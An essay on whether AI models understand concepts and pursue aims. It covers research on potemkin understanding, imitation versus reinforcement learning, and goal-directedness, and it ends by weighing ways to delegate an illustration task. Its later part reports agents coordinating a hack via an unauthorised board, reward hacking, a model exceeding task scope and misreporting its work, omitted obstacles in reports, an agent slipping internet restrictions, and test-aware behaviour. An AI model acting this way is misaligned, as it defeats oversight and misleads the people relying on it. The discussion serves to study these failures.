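Language models can also fail to apply concepts that they define correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. GPT-4o explained it correctly, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it did not.

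They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside. Their definition starts from how exams work. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can show whether someone has understood. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will reveal the mistake when she defines one.

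Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that is 1 for anything valid under that interpretation and 0 for anything else. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* matches *f*\* on a keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

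They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models:

- misjudged whether something was an example of the concept in about 27% of cases, where guessing would give 50%;
- failed to produce an example that met certain conditions in 40% of cases;
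- failed to edit an example as required in 40% of cases.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because a single mistake outside the keystone makes *f* differ from *f*\*. A poet who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku still understands haikus. How often a system fails is more informative than whether it ever fails, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who could define the concepts would fail the same tasks. They instead give examples of mistakes they think such people would not make. That claim is convincing for simple rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, because a person who knew the definition might well disagree with the experts who set the correct answers.

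They also checked whether the models' answers were consistent. Each model wrote something intended as an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason step by step, did so about 2% of the time.

However, a model could apply a consistent standard that is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example under certain conditions, though the two tests used different instructions, so their numbers are not strictly comparable.

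*Beyond Prediction* (2026) found the opposite gap. Models saw examples that followed a hidden rule, then had to apply the rule to new cases and state it. They were considerably better at applying it, as people often are. When they stated the rule, they tended to include nearly all of the seven or eight features in each example, although the rule depended on only about three or four.

### Gaps between making and explaining in people

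Artists such as Neil Young often cannot explain where their ideas come from, but we do not usually conclude that they understand nothing. Many critics can explain exactly what makes a sonnet good but could not write one. Few people would understand art if understanding it required being able both to make it and to explain it.

Some people cannot answer questions about work they have just finished. After certain strokes, a person may be able to write a sentence but not read it back. She still understood it while writing, because she knew what she wanted to say. So a model's wrong answers about its own story do not prove that it wrote the story without understanding.

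But she can say aloud what she meant, which is other evidence that she understands. A defender of AI needs other evidence too, and evidence of inner models is the best candidate. If researchers found that GPT-4 had tracked the friends' designs internally while writing about them, its wrong answer would look like trouble retrieving information it had. Without such evidence, it could equally have been writing plausible sentences without tracking the designs.

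Artists who cannot explain their work can usually tell when it is going badly, as Young can when he is forcing a song. GPT-4o detected that its word did not rhyme, but only after writing it. This resembles a beginner at the piano who hears each wrong note as she plays it, and who lacks control more than understanding. A writer with the same problem could cross out the word. Letting the model revise would show whether it can correct the errors it detects.

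Contradictory judgements are harder to excuse, because a model that calls the same line a rhyme in one conversation and not in another has no stable standard to revise by. Its revisions may only replace one arbitrary choice with another. This is a good reason to deny that GPT-4o understood some of these concepts in the sense Gaut's account of creativity requires. It is a much weaker objection to models that rarely contradict themselves, though their standards may still be wrong.

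## Whether the systems pursue aims or copy the behaviour of those who do

A system might represent everything in a portrait correctly without trying to make the portrait good. Trying requires an aim, and a system with an aim changes its methods when circumstances change. Researchers could therefore test for an aim by changing the circumstances and observing whether the system changes its methods.

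### Copying actions, earning rewards and inferring aims

Engineers who want a machine to do what a skilled person does can train it to copy the person's actions, reward it for good results, or have it work out what the person was trying to achieve. In the formulas below, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*.

Behavioural cloning uses a record of *m* situations and what the demonstrator did in each. Training looks for the π that makes this sum as large as possible:

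log π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) + log π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) + … + log π(*a*ₘ | *s*ₘ)

Each term increases with the probability the system gives to the demonstrator's action, so the sum measures only agreement with the demonstrator. Language models are pretrained in the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

Reinforcement learning looks for the π that maximises the expected total reward over *n* steps:

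E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ]

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, and E is the average over all possible outcomes when the system follows π. The formula has no term for a demonstrator.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the demonstrator's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make this behaviour the best available:

E_demonstrator[*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ] ≥ E_π[*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ], for every π

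Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an expert is pursuing, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then find the behaviour that earns the most of that reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) explains that a system that copies learns how an expert solves a task, while one that uses inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer why the expert acts that way. It adds that a copier is not generally meant to outperform the expert, but a system that has inferred the expert's reward sometimes can.

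Suppose people in a park walk from a bench to a fountain four squares to the right. A wall next to the bench forces them to take an eight-square route around it. Reaching the fountain earns 10 points and each step loses 1, so this route scores 10 − 8 = 2. Of 100 walkers, 90 go round the top of the wall and 10 go round the bottom, which is equally far.

If *p* is the probability that a copier goes up from the bench, its total for that choice is 90 log *p* + 10 log(1 − *p*). This is about −69 when *p* is 0.5 and reaches its maximum, about −33, when *p* is 0.9. After training, the copier goes up 90% of the time and down 10%, as the people did. Training on the reward favours neither route.

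Now someone removes the wall. The direct route takes four steps and scores 6. A pure copier that receives only its position gets the same input at the bench as before, so it still takes the detour and scores 2. A system that aims to reach the fountain, and can tell that the wall is gone, walks straight there.

A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning will also go straight to the fountain if it has inferred the right reward. But people's detours fit equally well with the aim of reaching the fountain without crossing the middle of the park. They even fit a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every route equally good. Watching more people walk round the wall cannot show which reward is correct while the wall stands.

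### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

It would be easy to conclude that cloned systems only copy and that systems trained on rewards have aims. Neither conclusion follows.

Suppose developers train a system on the reward while the wall is always there, and then stop training. The system may have learned only which way to move from each square. If so, it will take the same detour as the copier when the wall disappears. It would discover the direct route only if training continued and it happened to try going right.

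Something similar happened with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was for collecting the coin, but during training, running to the end had always earned it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes this experiment and adds that agents trained with the coin in many different places learned to pursue it.

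Copying can also produce more than a fixed routine. A system trained to copy people walking through hundreds of parks, some with walls and some without, may copy them best by working out where each person is going. It could then take a direct route through a park it had never encountered, although its training only rewarded it for matching what people did.

Predicting people with aims often requires information about those aims. Suppose half the people in a park are going to a café and half to a station. At one fork, 90% of the café-goers turn left, but only 10% of the station-goers do. Someone who turns left therefore has a 90% chance of going to the café. At the next fork, everyone going to the café turns left and everyone else turns right, so she has a 90% chance of turning left again.

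A predictor that uses the first turn will give "left" a probability of 0.9 at the second fork, for an average penalty of about 0.33 on such people. One that ignores it can do no better than 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. Training therefore favours the predictor that keeps track of where people are going. Similarly, a language model can better predict the next sentence of a letter of complaint if its internal state reflects that the writer wants a refund.

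### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained its Go programs in both ways. For AlphaGo, it first used behavioural cloning, training a network to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions in their games. The network predicted the human move about 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved it through reinforcement learning, by having it play against versions of itself and strengthening the moves that led to wins.

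The thirty-seventh move, which impressed Lee Sedol, shows the difference between pursuing an aim and copying those who do. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, so a program that only copied human play would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo played it because its search and its estimates of who was ahead favoured the move.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was trained without human games. It was given only the rules, started with random moves, and learned from a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves but worse at playing Go.

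AlphaGo Zero's purposeful play therefore cannot come from copying people. The program adapts its moves to its opponent's, and everything it does is organised around winning. That is enough for it to have an aim, although DeepMind chose the aim and, as enactivists would point out, nothing bad happens to the program if it loses. Winning is also its only aim, whereas a human player might lose on purpose to encourage a child.

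Art has no equivalent of winning a game, but developers can train an image model on scores from a reward model, which is based on people's comparisons of pictures. This is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from people's own attempts at the task instead. An image model trained this way might acquire an aim, but the training would favour pictures the raters like, which may not be the best ones.

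### Representing an aim, playing a character and having an aim

A crime novelist represents a thief's aim when working out how he would steal jewels from a museum. An actor playing the thief says and does what someone with that aim would. Only the thief is trying to get the jewels. If the museum moves them to another city, the thief changes his plans, but the actor performs as usual.

Language models can do something like what the novelist and the actor do. If a user asks for a speech by a forger who wants to fool a museum, a chatbot can write one in which every sentence serves the forger's purpose. If the user then asks for the museum director's reply, the chatbot switches to the opposite purpose. It clearly used information about both characters' aims, but this is no reason to think it wanted the forgery to succeed.

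An agent with tools is harder to classify. Suppose it plays a forger and can use an image generator and an online auction site. To play the part well, it has to produce a convincing forgery, correct its mistakes and find a buyer. Because it changes its methods to bring about a real sale, it has that aim for as long as it plays the part. Similarly, an actor playing a chess champion in a real match would have to try to win.

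Real agents can keep up an effort for days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

Playing a character with an aim still differs from having one in how long the aim lasts and what can end it. When a model plays a forger, the forger's aim disappears once the user asks for something else. But developers train chatbots to play much the same helpful assistant in every conversation, and a part a model plays almost all the time is harder to distinguish from its own character.

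Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, suggest that the difference between pursuing aims and copying those who do lies in the system's own history. On their account, an agent need not be alive or conscious, but its actions and goals must always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, what it is able to do, and what its surroundings allow. Its actions and goals must also change these things in turn. For example, a cat may develop a liking for pushing mugs off tables, whereas people decide what a Mars rover explores and how.

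Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but that adding memory and tools might make agency possible. Their account explains why a painter's aims seem to be her own even if she learned them from a teacher, because she has adapted them over years of work. A chatbot that starts every conversation from the same stored numbers has no such history. An agent that keeps notes on its work and changes its goals based on them comes closer to having one.

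### Tools that nobody demonstrated

Pursuing an aim sometimes requires finding a new way to achieve it. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compared how well children, adults and models do this. One problem was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, which people associate with sleeves but which would not help; a plant pot, which looks different from a sleeve but would protect the hand; and a succulent, which is useless.

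When asked to find a substitute tool, 42 children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, and 30 adults did so 95.7% of the time. In a separate task, they chose the object that went best with the usual tool, such as the lid with the sleeve. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, were almost as good as people at this matching task but much worse at finding a substitute. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of invention.

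*Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) disputes this conclusion. It cites scores of 58.9% for GPT-3.5 and 75.9% for GPT-4 from the same line of research. GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, yet nobody concluded that children struggle to innovate. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also suggests that the earlier failures did not reflect a fixed limit on what models can learn from text.

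Yiu and colleagues also describe experiments with a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on it. In some versions one block is enough, while others need a combination. Children as young as four worked out the rule by trying blocks themselves. When the researchers described the children's observations to language models, the models had trouble working out the rule.

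The models did not choose any blocks to try, so this result concerns their ability to draw conclusions, not whether they would investigate on their own. Some models also cited the researchers' earlier papers as the source of their answers, which makes even their correct answers hard to interpret. All of the models tested are now old.

Even if a model chooses the plant pot every time, it is solving the experimenter's problem. That would show that it can find a means to an end, which is a large part of pursuing an aim, but not that it has an aim of its own.

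The research on children also blurs the contrast between copying and having aims. According to Yiu and colleagues, children who want to learn a skill tend to copy what a person meant to do and leave out apparent mistakes and failed attempts. Their copying therefore takes the other person's goal into account. A model that learned to leave out people's mistakes would be copying more intelligently, but might still have no goal of its own.

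### Rhymes planned before the line

Pearson and colleagues say that AI systems appear unable to represent or desire their results before producing them. Research on rhyming poems is evidence against the claim about representation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features representing possible rhymes, including "rabbit", had become active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Such interventions did not work elsewhere in the text.

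The model had therefore represented a possible ending before it wrote the line, and this representation affected what it wrote. This is a little like a poet choosing a rhyme and then looking for a way to reach it.

Other models do this less clearly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from three families and could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three. The information was stronger in larger models. But when they replaced the activations with ones from another poem, only Gemma-3-27B depended on this information. The rest seemed to contain it without using it at the line break.

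*What's the plan?* reports that researchers could change many models' rhymes by adjusting the models' activations. This does not contradict Ma and Rui, because a large enough adjustment can change a model's rhyme even if the model would not normally use the information in those activations to choose it.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter test, which counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes both that word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models passed this test in simple cases. With rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

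So it is no longer reasonable to say that language models can never represent a target in advance. But a rhyme is only one word, while a poet may have an aim for the whole poem. These experiments also do not show desire, the other part of Pearson and colleagues' claim. To find evidence of desire, researchers would have to test whether a model adjusts its writing to keep its rhyme when something interferes.

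### A definition of intention

Ward and colleagues offer a definition of intention that researchers can test. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have no reason to act as she does if the outcome were guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them.

Stated more precisely, an agent that follows plan π intends a set of outcomes *Y* if there is some alternative plan π′ for which:

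E[*U* from π] ≤ E[*U* from π′, with *Y* guaranteed]

*U* is how good the result is for the agent. *Y* must also be as small as possible, so that it excludes outcomes that played no part in the agent's reasons.

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the garage is worth $20,000 to him and the insurance pays $50,000, so burning it down gains him $30,000 and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If the payment were guaranteed either way, leaving the garage alone would gain him $50,000, so he intended to get the payment. If only the destruction of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

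The definition also gives the right answer about Gaut's spilled paint. The person walking through the studio would have walked the same way if a beautiful painting had been guaranteed to appear anyway, so she did not intend to make one.

A model's beliefs and values are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which the researcher guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. When researchers placed the coin in front of the first CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, which suggests that it had not been running there to get a coin. The agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

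Ward and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but went on if the user mentioned an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

But the test does not distinguish having an aim from playing a character who has it, since GPT-4 would hint in either case. It also covers some very simple systems. A thermostat seems to intend a room to be warm, because it stops heating the room if the sun has already warmed it. Ward and colleagues accept that their test applies to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles one that always does what is best for its goals.

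Language models raise another problem, because researchers can usually guarantee an outcome only by changing the prompt. In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have identified what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Researchers could reduce this problem by guaranteeing the same outcome in several different ways.

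### Measuring how far systems pursue a goal

Researchers use "goal-directedness" to mean how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. One proposal measures this by how well someone can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it is trying to achieve the goal, which quantifies Dennett's intentional stance.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. They start with a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three aims predict the same run. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wants cheese behaves just like one that is wandering. If there are two mice, what each should do may depend on what the other is trying to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry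 out.

They conclude that these measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. They are right that behaviour never identifies a single aim, but experiments can rule some aims out. For example, AlphaGo would often give up points for a safer win, so it was not trying to win by as much as possible. People's aims are also open to many descriptions, yet we can still find out whether someone came to a party for the food or the company.

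Another difficulty is that a system may fail because it lacks ability, not because it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

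Suppose a model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. The model could reach 18 if it used its abilities fully, but it reaches 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on the parts of a task separately. In one part, the model measured a block with an inaccurate instrument and could repeat the measurement to improve its estimate. All the models took fewer measurements when this was a step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

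Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests the goal-directedness score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

Everitt and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, and only on goals given in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that skips measurements may therefore be pursuing a different goal, such as finishing quickly.

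In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, written maps of mazes and asked it to reach a goal square. In some mazes, it had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

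A system that only copied the earlier behaviour would have fetched the key every time, while one that aimed only to reach the goal square would have had no reason to detour for it. The model behaved much more like the second, but it still had some tendency to go for keys. This may come from its training data, since keys in stories and games are usually there to be picked up.

Arghal and colleagues also found a rough map of the maze in the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, along with plans for several moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This makes it less likely, at least in these mazes, that the model was merely producing moves that looked right.

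In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing software. They reasoned that a goal should be present before the action, be achievable in different ways, and last until the action is complete. They asked the model to write programs with several steps, such as one that checks a list for palindromes and then counts certain words.

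Researchers could use a small set of a language model's internal components to describe its next step in words more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began writing the code for that step. When they copied the activations of these components into a run in which the model was writing in another programming language, it carried out the same step up to 96% of the time, using different code. These figures may be somewhat too high, because another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches.

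The goal stayed detectable while the model wrote each step, but the model seemed to keep rereading the instructions, comparing them with what it had written, and doing whatever was left, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token. When Sen Sharma and colleagues interfered with what it read partway through a step, it switched to a different step. A cook may also keep checking a recipe, but she usually remembers what she is making.

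Models of this size also did not reliably keep to a goal when researchers put obstacles in their way. This is stronger evidence against their having aims than the rereading is, because part of having an aim is changing one's methods to get round obstacles.

A related problem is goal drift, in which an agent on a long task gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted more when the task was long, required adapting to changes, and put the agent under pressure to do something else. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents kept to their goal under such pressure while trading shares for an imaginary fund. But they often drifted too when they were given the trading record of a weaker agent that had drifted.

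The agent's failure to correct its predecessor's mistakes looks like copying, since an agent with a firm aim of making a profit should have corrected them. But a new employee taking over a colleague's work may also assume the colleague had good reasons for what they did. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that its predecessor had made mistakes and seeing whether it changed course.

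In nearly all these experiments, people supplied the goal. It is harder to find out whether models have goals that nobody gave them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers what models value from their decisions, and reports that all the models it tested had trouble describing the objective that best explained their own choices. A model's own account of its goals is therefore unreliable evidence of what they are.

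*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models did not act on their measured preferences. We would have a similar reason to doubt a person who says she loves painting but never picks up a brush. The study did not include the most advanced models, and it allows that models might pursue their preferences in situations it did not test.

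## What the dispute implies for how AI should be given tasks

Anyone who uses a generative system has to supply a goal, as the researchers did in nearly all the experiments on aims. People can give the system examples to copy, name an outcome for it to reach, or assign it part of the work while deciding the purpose themselves. Each method depends on different assumptions about the system and tends to fail in a different way.

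Suppose a children's publisher needs a cover illustration for the picture book about the lighthouse keeper and the seal. Its art director has an agent that can generate images, search the web and buy advertisements. She could give it any of these instructions:

- **Examples:** "Here are thirty covers from our list. Make one that belongs with them."
- **Outcome:** "Make the cover that will sell the most copies."
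- **Procedure:** "Read the book and ask me about anything unclear. Send me six rough sketches with different ideas behind them, and tell me what each idea gives up. I'll choose one for you to finish. Don't spend money or show the book to anyone."

### Examples to copy

Giving examples assumes that the thirty covers contain what the art director wants and that the system will pick out the features that matter, but not that the system has aims. The main advantage of examples is that she doesn't have to put her taste into words, since many people can recognise a house style but can't describe it. The likely result is a competent cover with soft colours, hand-drawn lettering and a small figure looking out to sea.

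If the system goes wrong, it will probably be by copying something incidental. Suppose twenty of the covers show a child in a yellow raincoat because one such book sold well and the publisher repeated the idea. The system may put a child in a raincoat on the new cover, even though the story has no child in it. This can happen because the covers fit many different ideas of what makes a good cover. The art director can reduce the problem by explaining why she chose each cover and by adding some that she rejected.

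Examples also help less when the picture needs something unusual. Yiu and colleagues found that the image generator DALL-E 2 was reasonably good at showing ordinary tools in ordinary use. When the caption named an unconventional tool, it could not combine the objects in a way that would do the job. DALL-E 2 is old, so this does not measure what current systems can do. But thirty covers of people looking out to sea will give a system little help in drawing a seal that turns the lighthouse lamp with its nose.

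Copying may be safer in one way. *Against Mimicry*, a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, discusses a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do in its place and then does that. A perfect copycat would never do anything its user would not do, so the art director's copycat would not break into a bookseller's computers to promote the book unless she would.

Christiano nevertheless argued against making mimicry the goal. One of his reasons is that copying a person can be harder than doing the task well. A system that tried to reproduce an illustrator's every brushstroke might get each one slightly wrong and produce a muddle, when it could have made a good cover in a simpler style. Mimicry also gives a system no incentive to use a better method than its user's, even if it could find one.

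The objection to the safety argument is that real systems copy people imperfectly. Developers train them on the work of huge numbers of people, some of whom lie and cut corners, and a prediction of what the art director would do is least reliable in situations she has never faced. One wrong prediction can also put the system in an even less familiar situation. Copying therefore limits what a system does only as far as its predictions are accurate and the person it copies is trustworthy.

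### Whether AI should imitate people at all

Some critics think imitating people is the wrong target for AI research. The computer scientist Michael Jordan argued in *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018) that imitating people is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the most important problems. He pointed out that civil engineering did not develop by trying to create an artificial bricklayer. He wanted researchers to pay more attention to systems that extend what people can do, and to networks of people, machines and data that work well together.

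The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave a different reason in *The Turing Trap* (2022). A machine that does a worker's job can replace her, so she loses bargaining power, but one that does what she cannot do may make her work more valuable. He imagined machines that automated everything people did in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics without working, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes.

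On Brynjolfsson's view, a system that shows how a cover will look to a colour-blind child or from across a bookshop is more desirable than one that paints exactly like the publisher's illustrators. But whether a system helps or replaces people depends on whose job we consider. A sketching tool may let the art director do more because it does work she used to pay an illustrator for.

Developers can also train a system by imitation without using it to replace anyone. Chatbots can take instructions in ordinary language largely because their developers trained them on human writing, and people use these chatbots to do things they could not do before. Jordan and Brynjolfsson are therefore more convincing about what companies should build and sell than about how engineers should train it.

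### An outcome to reach

Asking for the best-selling cover assumes that someone can measure the outcome, that the publisher really wants that outcome, and that the system will change its methods to reach it. If so, the agent may find something that nobody would have thought to demonstrate. It might generate two hundred covers, buy a small advertisement for each, and discover that parents respond best to a close-up of the seal's face, unlike anything else on the publisher's list.

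The likely fault is that the winning cover shows a gold medal for a prize the book never won. The art director did not ask for an honest cover because it did not occur to her that she had to. Any illustrator would have taken that requirement for granted.

The medal could go wrong in two ways. First, if the agent counts clicks and the medal attracts clicks but no buyers, the agent has raised its score without achieving the outcome, which engineers call reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that, across 25 scenarios run by the testing company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Second, if the medal does sell more books, the agent has done exactly what the art director asked, and a low rate of reward hacking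 will not protect her.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case for learning from outcomes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data alone cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, and suggest that a system that learned to copy human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. They also object to rewarding a system based on how people judge its plan before anyone tries it, because people will reject good ideas they don't appreciate.

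Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems should learn over long periods from the results of their actions. A fitness system could use its user's heart rate and sleep quality as its reward, and a Spanish tutor could use exam results. For the cover, this would mean showing it to readers instead of relying on the art director's guess about what they will like.

Sales can be measured, but they do not show whether the picture suits the story or will still look good in twenty years. Silver and Sutton propose that users' feedback could adjust what the system is rewarded for. That would help, but the result would again depend on people's judgement. Silver and Sutton also accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act by themselves for long periods.

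### Why a delegated outcome needs limits

Giving the agent only an outcome leaves the methods open, so it might also do things the art director would have forbidden. It could post unpublished pages on a parents' forum to find out which scene people like, or use the publisher's account to hire a photographer.

OpenAI met this kind of problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had trouble with "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than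 its predecessor, and sometimes gave users a false account of what it had or had not done.

OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra to finish difficult tasks without human help, and it was better at this than earlier models. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The model had become less lazy but worse at staying within scope.

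The trade-off makes sense if having an aim includes changing one's methods to get around obstacles. The art director wants the agent to try another image generator if the first stops working, but not to find another way to post pages online after she has refused to let it. Both the broken tool and her refusal are obstacles to producing the best-selling cover. An agent that pursues only that outcome has no reason to treat them differently, so she has to tell it which obstacles to respect.

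An art director who asks an AI agent for a cover also needs a truthful report of what it did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. The art director should therefore check the record of which tools the agent used as well as reading its summary.

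Tests cannot fully show how an agent will behave in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether agents get around explicit refusals, exceed their permissions or mislead users about obstacles. A model may recognise such a test and act differently. In one study, models that often reasoned about being in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected test awareness to make models look better than they are. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the results are useful for comparing them.

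A limit that software enforces, such as an account with only $50 in it, depends less on the agent's cooperation, but it can still fail. Mint reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question.

### A procedure in which people choose the ends

Working by procedure requires fewer assumptions about the system. The agent does not need good taste or aims of its own, but the art director has to recognize a good cover and pay attention throughout. The cover will probably reflect reasons that are not in the thirty examples or any sales figures. For example, she might choose a sketch of the lamp shining on an empty sea and leave the seal off the cover because she wants children to be surprised when it appears.

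Dung distinguishes systems that only present information for a person to act on from systems that act under a person's supervision. The art director uses the agent in both ways. It only makes suggestions while she is choosing an idea, then finishes the picture under her supervision. She can supervise the finishing lightly because she has already made the choices she cares about most.

The likely problem is that she has less choice than she seems to. The six sketches may be one idea in six colour schemes, since models tend to repeat themselves. On a busy day she may approve the first one. She may also reject the best sketch because it is unfamiliar, which is Silver and Sutton's objection to relying on human judgement.

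In 2026, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, in *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, made a general case for working in this way with language models. They divide creative work into exploring ideas, refining them and choosing between them, and think that people should have the final decision, above all when choosing. They recommend that a model should:

- ask for clarification before it starts if a request is ambiguous;
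- produce drafts for people to criticise instead of finished work;
- explain how its recommendation differs from what the user would probably have chosen;
- keep a record of what came from the person and what came from the model.

One system, FlexMind, lets users ask about the drawbacks of each idea it suggests and how to reduce them. The answers then become requests for revision. In a study, users rated the resulting ideas as better and deeper.

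Gallotta and colleagues partly base their case on an "insurmountable novelty ceiling". They argue that language models tend towards common patterns, and that training on people's preferences makes the models more conventional still. But they cite small specialised models that sometimes do better than people at particular tasks. They also cite a training method that led people to judge a model's writing more novel, though often with some loss of quality. If training can change how novel the writing is, the ceiling is not fixed.

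There is a better reason to let the art director decide, and it applies however skilled the agent is. Whether to keep the seal a secret depends on what the publisher wants the book to do for children. A brilliant human illustrator could argue for putting the seal on the cover, but the art director would still decide.

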